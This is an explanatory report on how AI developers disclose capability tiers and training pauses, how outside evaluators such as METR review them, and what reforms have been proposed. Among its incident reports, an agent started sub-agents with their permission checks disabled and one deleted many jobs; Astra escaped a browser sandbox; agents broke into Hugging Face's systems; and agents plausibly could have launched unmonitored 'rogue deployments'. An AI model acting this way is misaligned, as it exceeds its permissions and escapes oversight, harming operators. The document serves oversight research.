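# What AI developers disclose about capability tiers and training pauses

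## What capability tiers and training pauses are

A capability tier is a level of capability defined in an AI developer's own safety rules. Once the developer judges that a model has reached that level, for example because it can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, the rules call for particular safeguards. A training pause is a deliberate halt or delay of some stage in a model's development. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, announced both several times in 2026. Outsiders learn about models still in development mostly from such announcements.

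OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a blog post of 1 September, states that the company's new model Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold under our Preparedness Framework" because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. A model can also meet the threshold by being able to devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish, and the sentence doesn't specify whether Astra can do this too. It also doesn't specify how far past the threshold Astra is, how it rates on biology or AI research (where OpenAI keeps separate tiers), or which parts of its training were running that day. The rest of the post supplies some of these details. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI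 had restarted one large training run on 28 August and was still holding back "some smaller experimental training runs", but the post doesn't give the size of the large run or the number of smaller ones.

The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it was concerned that the largest could be misused. Written frameworks followed in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December.

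### The stages of development

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves, and it starts before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes "snapshots" of the models taken at various points during training.

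Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company first deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff, whose uses included research, model training and security. Release gives people outside the company access, though what they get may differ between users.

Developers divide this sequence differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses only three stages. The main protection during research is containing models in closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it is close monitoring and testing for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and during external deployment, it is defence against misuse and misalignment at scale. These stages don't separate pretraining from RL, so a statement that "research" has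 slowed could refer to either.

The stages also overlap, because a large developer works on several models at once. It can therefore stop one activity and carry on with the rest:

- Pretraining. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 while smaller-scale research went on, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported. It released two other models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company.
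- RL. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced a two-week halt to RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.
- Evaluation and other running of finished or half-finished models, which engineers call inference. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.
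- Internal deployment. Anthropic is trying out a rule that for 14 days after training ends, it will not use a model that advances the frontier in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reported that security and safety researchers may still use such a model in those two weeks, once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe.
- Release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June, as Tech Trenches recounts.

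The word "pause" is imprecise, and sources describe Anthropic's pretraining decision differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a "delay". On the same day, forum user StanislavKrym (2026) used the stronger term "paused" in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The passage StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei says "delayed", and Mynavi News reports that Amodei thinks halting or pausing AI development is neither practical nor desirable. Whichever word a company uses, readers need to know which stage of training is affected, for which model and for how long. Amodei gave the stage and a minimum length, but identified the model only as "our next model".

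### The tiers and what they trigger

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability tiers, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm "with no ready precedent".

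OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have security controls at its High standard, protections against misuse before external deployment, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

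A model reaches the Critical tier if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the tier if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

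OpenAI can release a model that reaches its Critical tier. It released Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the tier. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under the 2023 Beta version of its framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards counted, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The 2025 version dropped "low" and "medium" and based "high" and "critical" on what a model can do before safeguards, so comparing "Critical" ratings from different years requires checking which version was in force. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026, when Astra was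 already suspected of reaching that tier, it still described the update as future work.

A tier is a judgement based partly on test scores. OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which staff set "indicative thresholds" in advance. The results go into a report to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them with other evidence and can ask for deeper study by human experts. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with hidden targets, in August 2025, and that a successor scored 76% in November. OpenAI's written definition of the High tier contains no percentage, so an outsider cannot convert such a score into a tier.

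Anthropic's tiers for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. The June 2026 system card describes CB-1 as capability around the synthesis of "non-novel weapons" and CB-2 as capability around novel ones. The February risk report describes the matching threats in more detail. The first is that individuals or small groups with limited resources could gain access to known weapons. The second is that moderately resourced actors, such as a team with expert backing, could produce novel weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic calls the second "an inherently uncertain threat model".

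Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) against the risk from known weapons. It includes classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, a search for widely available ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. For novel weapons, the February report lists only continued monitoring of capabilities, with the same classifiers as a possible later measure. At that time, Anthropic judged its best model to be below the CB-2 threshold. In June it still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

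Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for AI research ability, so the same model could plausibly be High at OpenAI and under the threshold at Anthropic. The 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Version 3 replaced that text in February 2026. The risk report published under version 3 describes the danger as automated research that "rapidly accelerates progress in technical fields", and the measures against it are monitoring for research ability and for dangerous goals. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic then judged the model to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers". OpenAI defines High as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024, and requires High-standard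 security in response. It defines Critical as either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Development must halt at Critical until a Critical standard exists, as it must in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level, or CCL, as a point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cybersecurity CCL if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches a CCL, the framework calls for tighter security around the weights and, before external launch, a review of the safety case, which is a structured argument that risks are acceptably low. For the CCLs that concern AI research, the company extended that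 review to large-scale internal deployment. All of Google DeepMind's levels are called "critical", so a CCL is not the counterpart of OpenAI's Critical tier.

No capability tier is used by all of these companies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that developers could cross only after providing proof of safeguards. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the closest thing to a model's "IQ", and that it should be combined with other tests.

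The verb in a tier statement also indicates how much evidence the developer claims to have. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, meaning that it lacked the evidence to do so; by 1 September it was reporting the capability as a finding. Anthropic "treats" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it accepts the safeguards without claiming that tests have proved them. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was similarly planning as though each new model could reach High.

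### Three kinds of label

CB-1 and Critical are tiers with written thresholds. Outsiders can read the definitions and argue about whether a reported result meets them, even if they don't see the evidence.

A class label uses a product name to mean "models about this strong". OpenAI requires its new monitoring for RL and tool-using evaluations on models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also writes of "Astra-class models", and "Mythos-class" is a similar label based on an Anthropic product name. No published measurement defines where such a class begins. Product names are also an unreliable guide to capability, because a reader might take two names for a weaker and a stronger model when both refer to the same weights. Anthropic sells one set of weights as Fable 5, which is for general use and has extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, which is for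 a small number of trusted partners and has some of those safeguards lifted.

An anonymous internal name, such as "Model 2", lets a company distinguish one unreleased model from another in a document. The name doesn't show how capable the model is unless the company adds a tier or a test result.

### Where disclosure happens

| Document | When it appears | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With a model's release, sometimes amended later | Researchers, customers, journalists |
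| Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Safety researchers, policymakers |
| Company blog post | Whenever the company chooses | Press, public, rival developers |
| Executive's essay or social media post | Whenever the executive chooses | Legislators, peers, public |
| Compliance framework or regulatory filing | When a law requires it | Regulators |
| Prospectus | Before a company sells shares to the public | Investors |

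A system card covers the model a developer is releasing. Anthropic's risk report covers all the company's activities, including models it runs only internally, and assesses safeguards as well as capabilities. One of its appendices is redacted. OpenAI promises to publish its test scope, its evaluation results and the reasons for its decision "for major deployments", but reserves the right to redact or summarise. That promise doesn't cover models it never deploys or training runs it stops, and news of either tends to come in a blog post.

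In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses legal vocabulary, listing the hazard that the Preparedness Framework divides into High and Critical as a "systemic risk" category called cyber offense.

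A company can also describe the same decision differently to different audiences. On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the registration document for its sale of shares, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". According to the blog Tech Trenches, the disclosure appeared among the risk factors, where the company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Five weeks later, in a public essay, Amodei described the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January" and presented it as evidence of a higher standard of safety. The blog's writer is otherwise scathing about the announcement but accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

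Some of these documents change after publication. OpenAI (2026) keeps Astra's system card as a web page, to which it added updated alignment results and an appendix on a new product in September. Anthropic revised its June card two days after release, rewriting its account of one set of safeguards. It is therefore safest to date quotations from system cards.

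## The case for specific public disclosure

Companies publish most of the documents described above when they release a model or when their managers choose to. Supporters of specific public disclosure think a developer should publish its best models' capabilities soon after discovering them, in a form that readers can compare across companies, and should include models that only its own staff use. In the fullest version of this view, the developer should also publish which training it has paused.

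People who disagree about regulation support the general demand for transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, took different views of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks after the veto, they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts both in a growing coalition for transparency, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

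### The argument from internal use

Companies use their strongest models before the public hears of them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes this gap of at least six weeks as its leading example. During that time, Anthropic's staff could use a model that finds and exploits zero-day flaws on its own, including in major operating systems and browsers, but the company had not officially told the public that it existed.

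The length of the gap varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release. Delaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap has shortened, though they concede in a footnote that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. They also give a reason to expect longer gaps in future, because a developer may not want competitors to use a model that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentions "Model 2", which the company uses heavily and has no plans to release.

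Internal use is risky partly because the models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights of other models, and because employees may use "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues consider two sources of harm. A model might act on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights out of the company, or an employee might steal the model or use it to build a weapon.

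There is some evidence for the danger from models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start what its *Progress Report* (2026) calls a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what was possible, and it covers only a minimal deployment.

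*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, describes a more concrete incident from Anthropic's August report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic was not logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that would confirm this.

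Outsiders can't prepare for or contest what they don't know about. Ball and Kokotajlo make a democratic argument for disclosure. AI companies say they want the public to decide AI policy, but the public can't deliberate about systems it doesn't know exist. It might pass bad laws, or fail to pass laws it needs. At worst, only a few companies and the top of the US government would know about a system powerful enough to change the world.

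People need less information to prepare for a new AI capability than to dispute a developer's safety claims. A hospital that learns that AI can now find flaws in common browsers can speed up its software updates without knowing how the developer trained the model. Someone who wants to dispute a company's claim that its model is safe needs the detailed evidence behind that claim.

So far the argument shows only that somebody outside the company should know. That could be a regulator, which could also prepare and object, but in confidence. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, argues that if only officials have the information, the technical experts they can consult about it work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing it with academics and rival companies helps, but the government then has to pick the right experts, and rival companies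 share a bias against industry-wide rules. If the information is public, anyone can write a risk analysis or find the mistakes in one. The case for *public* disclosure depends largely on whether a government could choose and staff a good enough panel without it.

### What developers would have to publish

Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal has four parts. A company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without disclosing how it achieved it. It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases, with redactions, so that scientists could criticise them, although no regulator would have to approve them. Employees who report extreme risks or breaches of the law would get legal protection.

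The capability notice depends on thresholds that the company writes itself. A model that is clearly stronger than its predecessor but crosses no threshold would trigger no notice, and a company that rewords a threshold also changes what it has to announce.

Delaney and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with each other. Their scheme covers a model if it poses a higher risk than anything its developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the model undermines the developer's previous safety case, the developer sends the regulator a new safety case within 14 days. A quarterly report covers the cumulative effect of small changes. Under a 14-day limit counted from 24 February, a regulator would have received a report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

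Their list of contents is also much longer. To show what a model can do, the developer reports, among other things, the share of software tasks it can solve in the company's own codebase, and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones. To show what the model is inclined to do, the developer reports the results of "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unwatched, and any misbehaviour that staff have noticed. To show what the model has the opportunity to do, the developer reports its permissions, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and the share of known bad actions that monitoring catches. The public gets a summary, and details of defences against employees go to the regulator in a confidential annex.

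In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, published a list of what it wants AI companies to disclose, focused on the use of AI to do AI research. IFP asks for general capability results, results on research tasks, figures on how far companies have automated their own work, risk management practices and incidents, and the documents that set out how their models should behave. The list also includes the difference in performance between a company's internal and public models on every measure, and how the company divides its computing power between pretraining, RL, other research and serving customers. IFP generally wants this information to be public. It thinks the commercial objections are manageable because the leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-level technical facts. But it wants the law to require disclosure only of risk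 management, incidents, whistleblowing and behaviour documents, and relies on staff pressure and industry bodies for the rest.

The AI Futures Project now asks for far more than Kokotajlo did in 2024. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until 2040. The group's transparency plan assumes a US-China deal. Nearly all code, experiments and training runs would become public immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside the data centres, and a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out. Any member of the public could buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. The group's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak this way. Its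 guess falls to about 47% if research took place inside a security boundary and the public saw only redacted reports from auditors. Most of that leakage would come from researchers who enter and leave, and the guess falls to about 14% if they could not leave. The group accepts the extra leakage from its plan because it worries more about poor regulation than about secret projects.

| Proposal | When a developer reports | What it reports | Who sees it |
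|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo | On first observing a major new capability | The capability, training goals, safety case | Public, with redactions and possibly without the company's name |
| Delaney and colleagues | Within 14 days of a significant rise in risk, and quarterly | Itemised evidence on ability, inclination and opportunity | Regulator in full, public in summary |
| IFP | No fixed trigger | Five categories of data, including the gap between internal and public models | Mostly the public |
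| AI Futures Project | Continuously | Nearly all research | Public, except weights and some data |

All four proposals cover models that a company hasn't released. Anthropic's proposed transparency framework, by contrast, calls for a system card when a developer deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an old one. If deployment means release, a model that stays inside the company never needs a card. All four proposals also call for outsiders to see how a company manages its risks, not only its test scores.

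None of the four lists has an entry for training pauses. The AI Futures Project's scheme would reveal them anyway, since anyone could watch the training runs. The computing power figures IFP proposes might reveal a long pause in RL if companies published them often enough. A company could follow the other two proposals in full and never mention that it had stopped a run. People who want developers to disclose pauses therefore have to add an entry for them that covers the training stage, the model and the duration.

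Disclosures are also hard to make comparable. Delaney and colleagues recommend STREAM, a reporting standard that METR staff contributed to. But when METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described STREAM, it focused on chemical and biological weapons, so it gave no common format for cybersecurity results.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and for better transparency about what companies do. A METR staff member has since described the limits of asking for specific items, in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent companies a questionnaire in which each question needed an obvious link to misalignment, and it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications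 staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked.

Every itemised list has this problem, because its writer has to know in advance what will matter. Delaney and colleagues reduce the problem somewhat by asking companies to explain what they leave out and to give the best arguments against their own conclusions. The METR staff member would like total research transparency but doesn't expect it, and hopes that assessors who work inside the companies can achieve much of it.

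### Whether frank companies pay for it

When disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports a failure may get an alarming headline, while a competitor that keeps quiet about the same failure gets none. If so, each frank report gives other companies a reason to publish less.

Press coverage of Anthropic's August report gives the objection some support. Axios ran the story under an accurate headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios made clear that the risk was still low. But Anthropic had raised the rating as a precaution, and wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A company that cared mainly about coverage could have kept the old rating and avoided the first half of that headline.

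The Axios article also quoted an AI analyst who thought that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if it did not pause while others did. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra. Disclosing a strong unreleased model had made Anthropic look less cautious than a competitor. However, OpenAI had also been open about its reasons for slowing down, so this is not a case of a company avoiding criticism by staying silent.

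Readers who read all 186 pages reacted differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of AI companies' safety documents, had been sceptical of these periodic reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he writes "It turns out I was wrong", because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described, but not that the company would admit to all of them. On balance, the report moderately improved his view.

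He still criticized its contents. He would be inclined to rate the misalignment risk "medium", and Anthropic's safety arguments left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better ones. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably notice if its models went badly wrong. He replied that, by its own admission, the company had failed to notice 141,006 evaluation runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The disclosure made him think Anthropic was more honest but less safe than he had thought, which is roughly what disclosure should do if the contents are bad.

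The security specialist also appreciates the candour and finds the incident accounts far more useful than the risk labels. In one incident, traffic from vendors collecting human feedback for Anthropic ran without the biology classifiers for eleven months. The setting responsible also turned off logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that this was not a minor incident. Both writers' praise depends on Anthropic not having hidden something worse, which neither could check.

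So there is a penalty for disclosure, but it seems to come mostly from headlines, and specialists give some credit in return. This evidence is thin because it comes from one report and a few readers, and people who choose to read 186 pages on AI risk probably value candour more than most customers or investors do. Anthropic published this second report six months after its first, so the reception of the first did not deter it. METR then published reviews of two sections of the second report, on 20 October and 5 November, which outside experts can't do for a company that publishes nothing.

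Supporters of disclosure can also reply that the penalty comes from companies reporting separately and in different forms. If every developer published its monitoring failures each quarter, readers could see whether Anthropic's were unusual. METR's pilot worked a little like this, since its main conclusion was about agents at "AI companies" in general and didn't single out any participant.

In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed another way to reduce the penalty. Companies could report new capabilities to the US government's AI Safety Institute, which could tell the public without naming the company. A hospital could still prepare, because it only needs to know that the capability exists. But nobody could hold the company to its safety framework without knowing which company it was. There are also so few frontier developers that readers might guess the name anyway.

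## The case for public summaries and private detail

Anthropic publishes its conclusions under its own name and shows much of the evidence only to a few outsiders who have agreed to keep it confidential. This is close to the reverse of the anonymous notices that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. People who favour this arrangement think the public mainly needs to know how dangerous a model is and whether someone competent with no stake in the answer has checked.

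Publishing some evidence would help people misuse a model. To show convincingly that a model can't help make a novel weapon, a developer has to describe what it got right and where it failed, and someone building the weapon could learn from both. Other details expose security weaknesses. If a company isn't logging what an employee's agents do on a sensitive cluster, as happened at Anthropic, the public has an interest in knowing, but disclosing the gap before the company closes it could help a thief. Even Delaney and colleagues would keep the details of defences against employees confidential.

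Trade secrets are more contentious. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the company's heavy redaction of a METR report in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company can sincerely hold both reasons, but a reader of a redacted passage can't tell which one applied.

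IFP replies that the leading companies already know most of the industry's technical facts. This is less convincing for the data METR saw, which included figures on how efficient Anthropic's training had become over time. A competitor that knows the general methods might still learn something from those figures.

Confidentiality also gives outsiders access to material that no company would publish. METR (2026) says the depth of access it had for its Frontier Risk Report let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. If the public would otherwise get no evidence at all, a summary by someone who has seen the private evidence is an improvement. The public still has to trust that person, and how much trust is reasonable depends on the terms they work under.

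### Who sees the full text

Anthropic and METR first tried this on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions so METR could compare them. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR (2026) reviewed both the redactions and the argument. The public version omitted five passages. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about specific parts of the report.

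Anthropic decides what to remove, and METR reads the whole text and can comment on the removals. The weak point is evidence that never goes into the report, because a company doesn't have to redact something it has only summarised. Anthropic left out evidence in this way in the next document METR reviewed, the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't read. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

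METR had a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which also reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review as well. It did neither, and METR was always free to tell people that a review was under way. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a general veto. A company with a veto can suppress an unfavourable review, and readers won't know that one is missing unless they know the evaluator had started work.

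### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work that research requires, and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. By then its models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests for autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

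The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it near zero. METR pointed out that a survey with these options can't show that a risk is very low, however many people answer it. It recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

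Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

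METR also saw how Anthropic had worded the survey. Anthropic named ASL-4, the safety level above the ASL-3 protections, in the title, and told staff in the introduction that their answers were a main input for ruling that level out or in. It put the crucial question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate the model's capabilities, as could Anthropic's decision to follow up only with those whose answers implied more risk, but rated both as minor issues. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

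A more serious criticism of the reasoning was that showing a model can't replace a researcher doesn't show that it isn't accelerating research. If AI systems ran all the experiments, did all the engineering and analysed all the results while people chose only the overall direction, the research would not be fully automated. But METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

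METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. With only that report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Two other things reassured it: its own tests of the model, and the fact that people outside the company had been using Opus 4.6 for months and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

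This is good evidence that private access can correct a public record. An outsider found a misreported result, and Anthropic was expected to fix it. METR then published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one that accounted for the expected correction, and advised people to read the first. Otherwise, later readers might never have known about the error.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report is less encouraging for models that stay inside a company. Outsiders can't observe such a model for months, so METR would lose one of its two main grounds for agreeing with the report. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and that if it hadn't received enough, it would probably have given some of the problems its most severe rating. The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, a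 month after Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Neither the report's conclusion nor METR's review covered that model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could find such problems sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He now wants legislation to require such steps. An evaluator on site might also be able to confirm that a company has paused a training run.

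The original promise was "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz thinks it was an excellent commitment that neither company has fully kept. He gives them credit for letting evaluators in at all, but argues that even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying to provide. McCandlish had already conceded in his post defending redaction that reviewers get a clearer picture the more access they have. He was explaining why Anthropic withheld details from the public, though, not why it might withhold them from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

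The phrase is also vague, because employees don't all have access to the same information. A researcher on one team may know nothing about another team's training methods, so a company could withhold those details from an evaluator and still say, with some justification, that it was treating the evaluator like an employee. But an evaluator checking whether the company is safe needs to be able to follow a problem across teams, which many employees can't do.

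METR's most intensive assessment of Anthropic so far gives an idea of where a company draws the line between public and private detail. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before the September commitment. McCandlish says it is separate from the embedded evaluators, so the terms of their access may not be the same. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of its access. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how training efficiency had changed, data on computing power, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about 15 interviews with key staff. Its team also met often with two researchers who did analysis for it and who, METR believes, know more than anyone else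 at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

This is much more than a questionnaire vetted by lawyers, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a small number of cases. An employee working on the same question might have faced fewer of these limits or been able to ask a colleague.

Evaluators with temporary access may also leave before they can check whether a company's fixes work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a review of OpenAI on 22 October, but the fixes had not been verified. An evaluator who stayed on after the report came out could check them.

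### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR published the results of the long assessment on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

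METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no significant bottleneck that would halt progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

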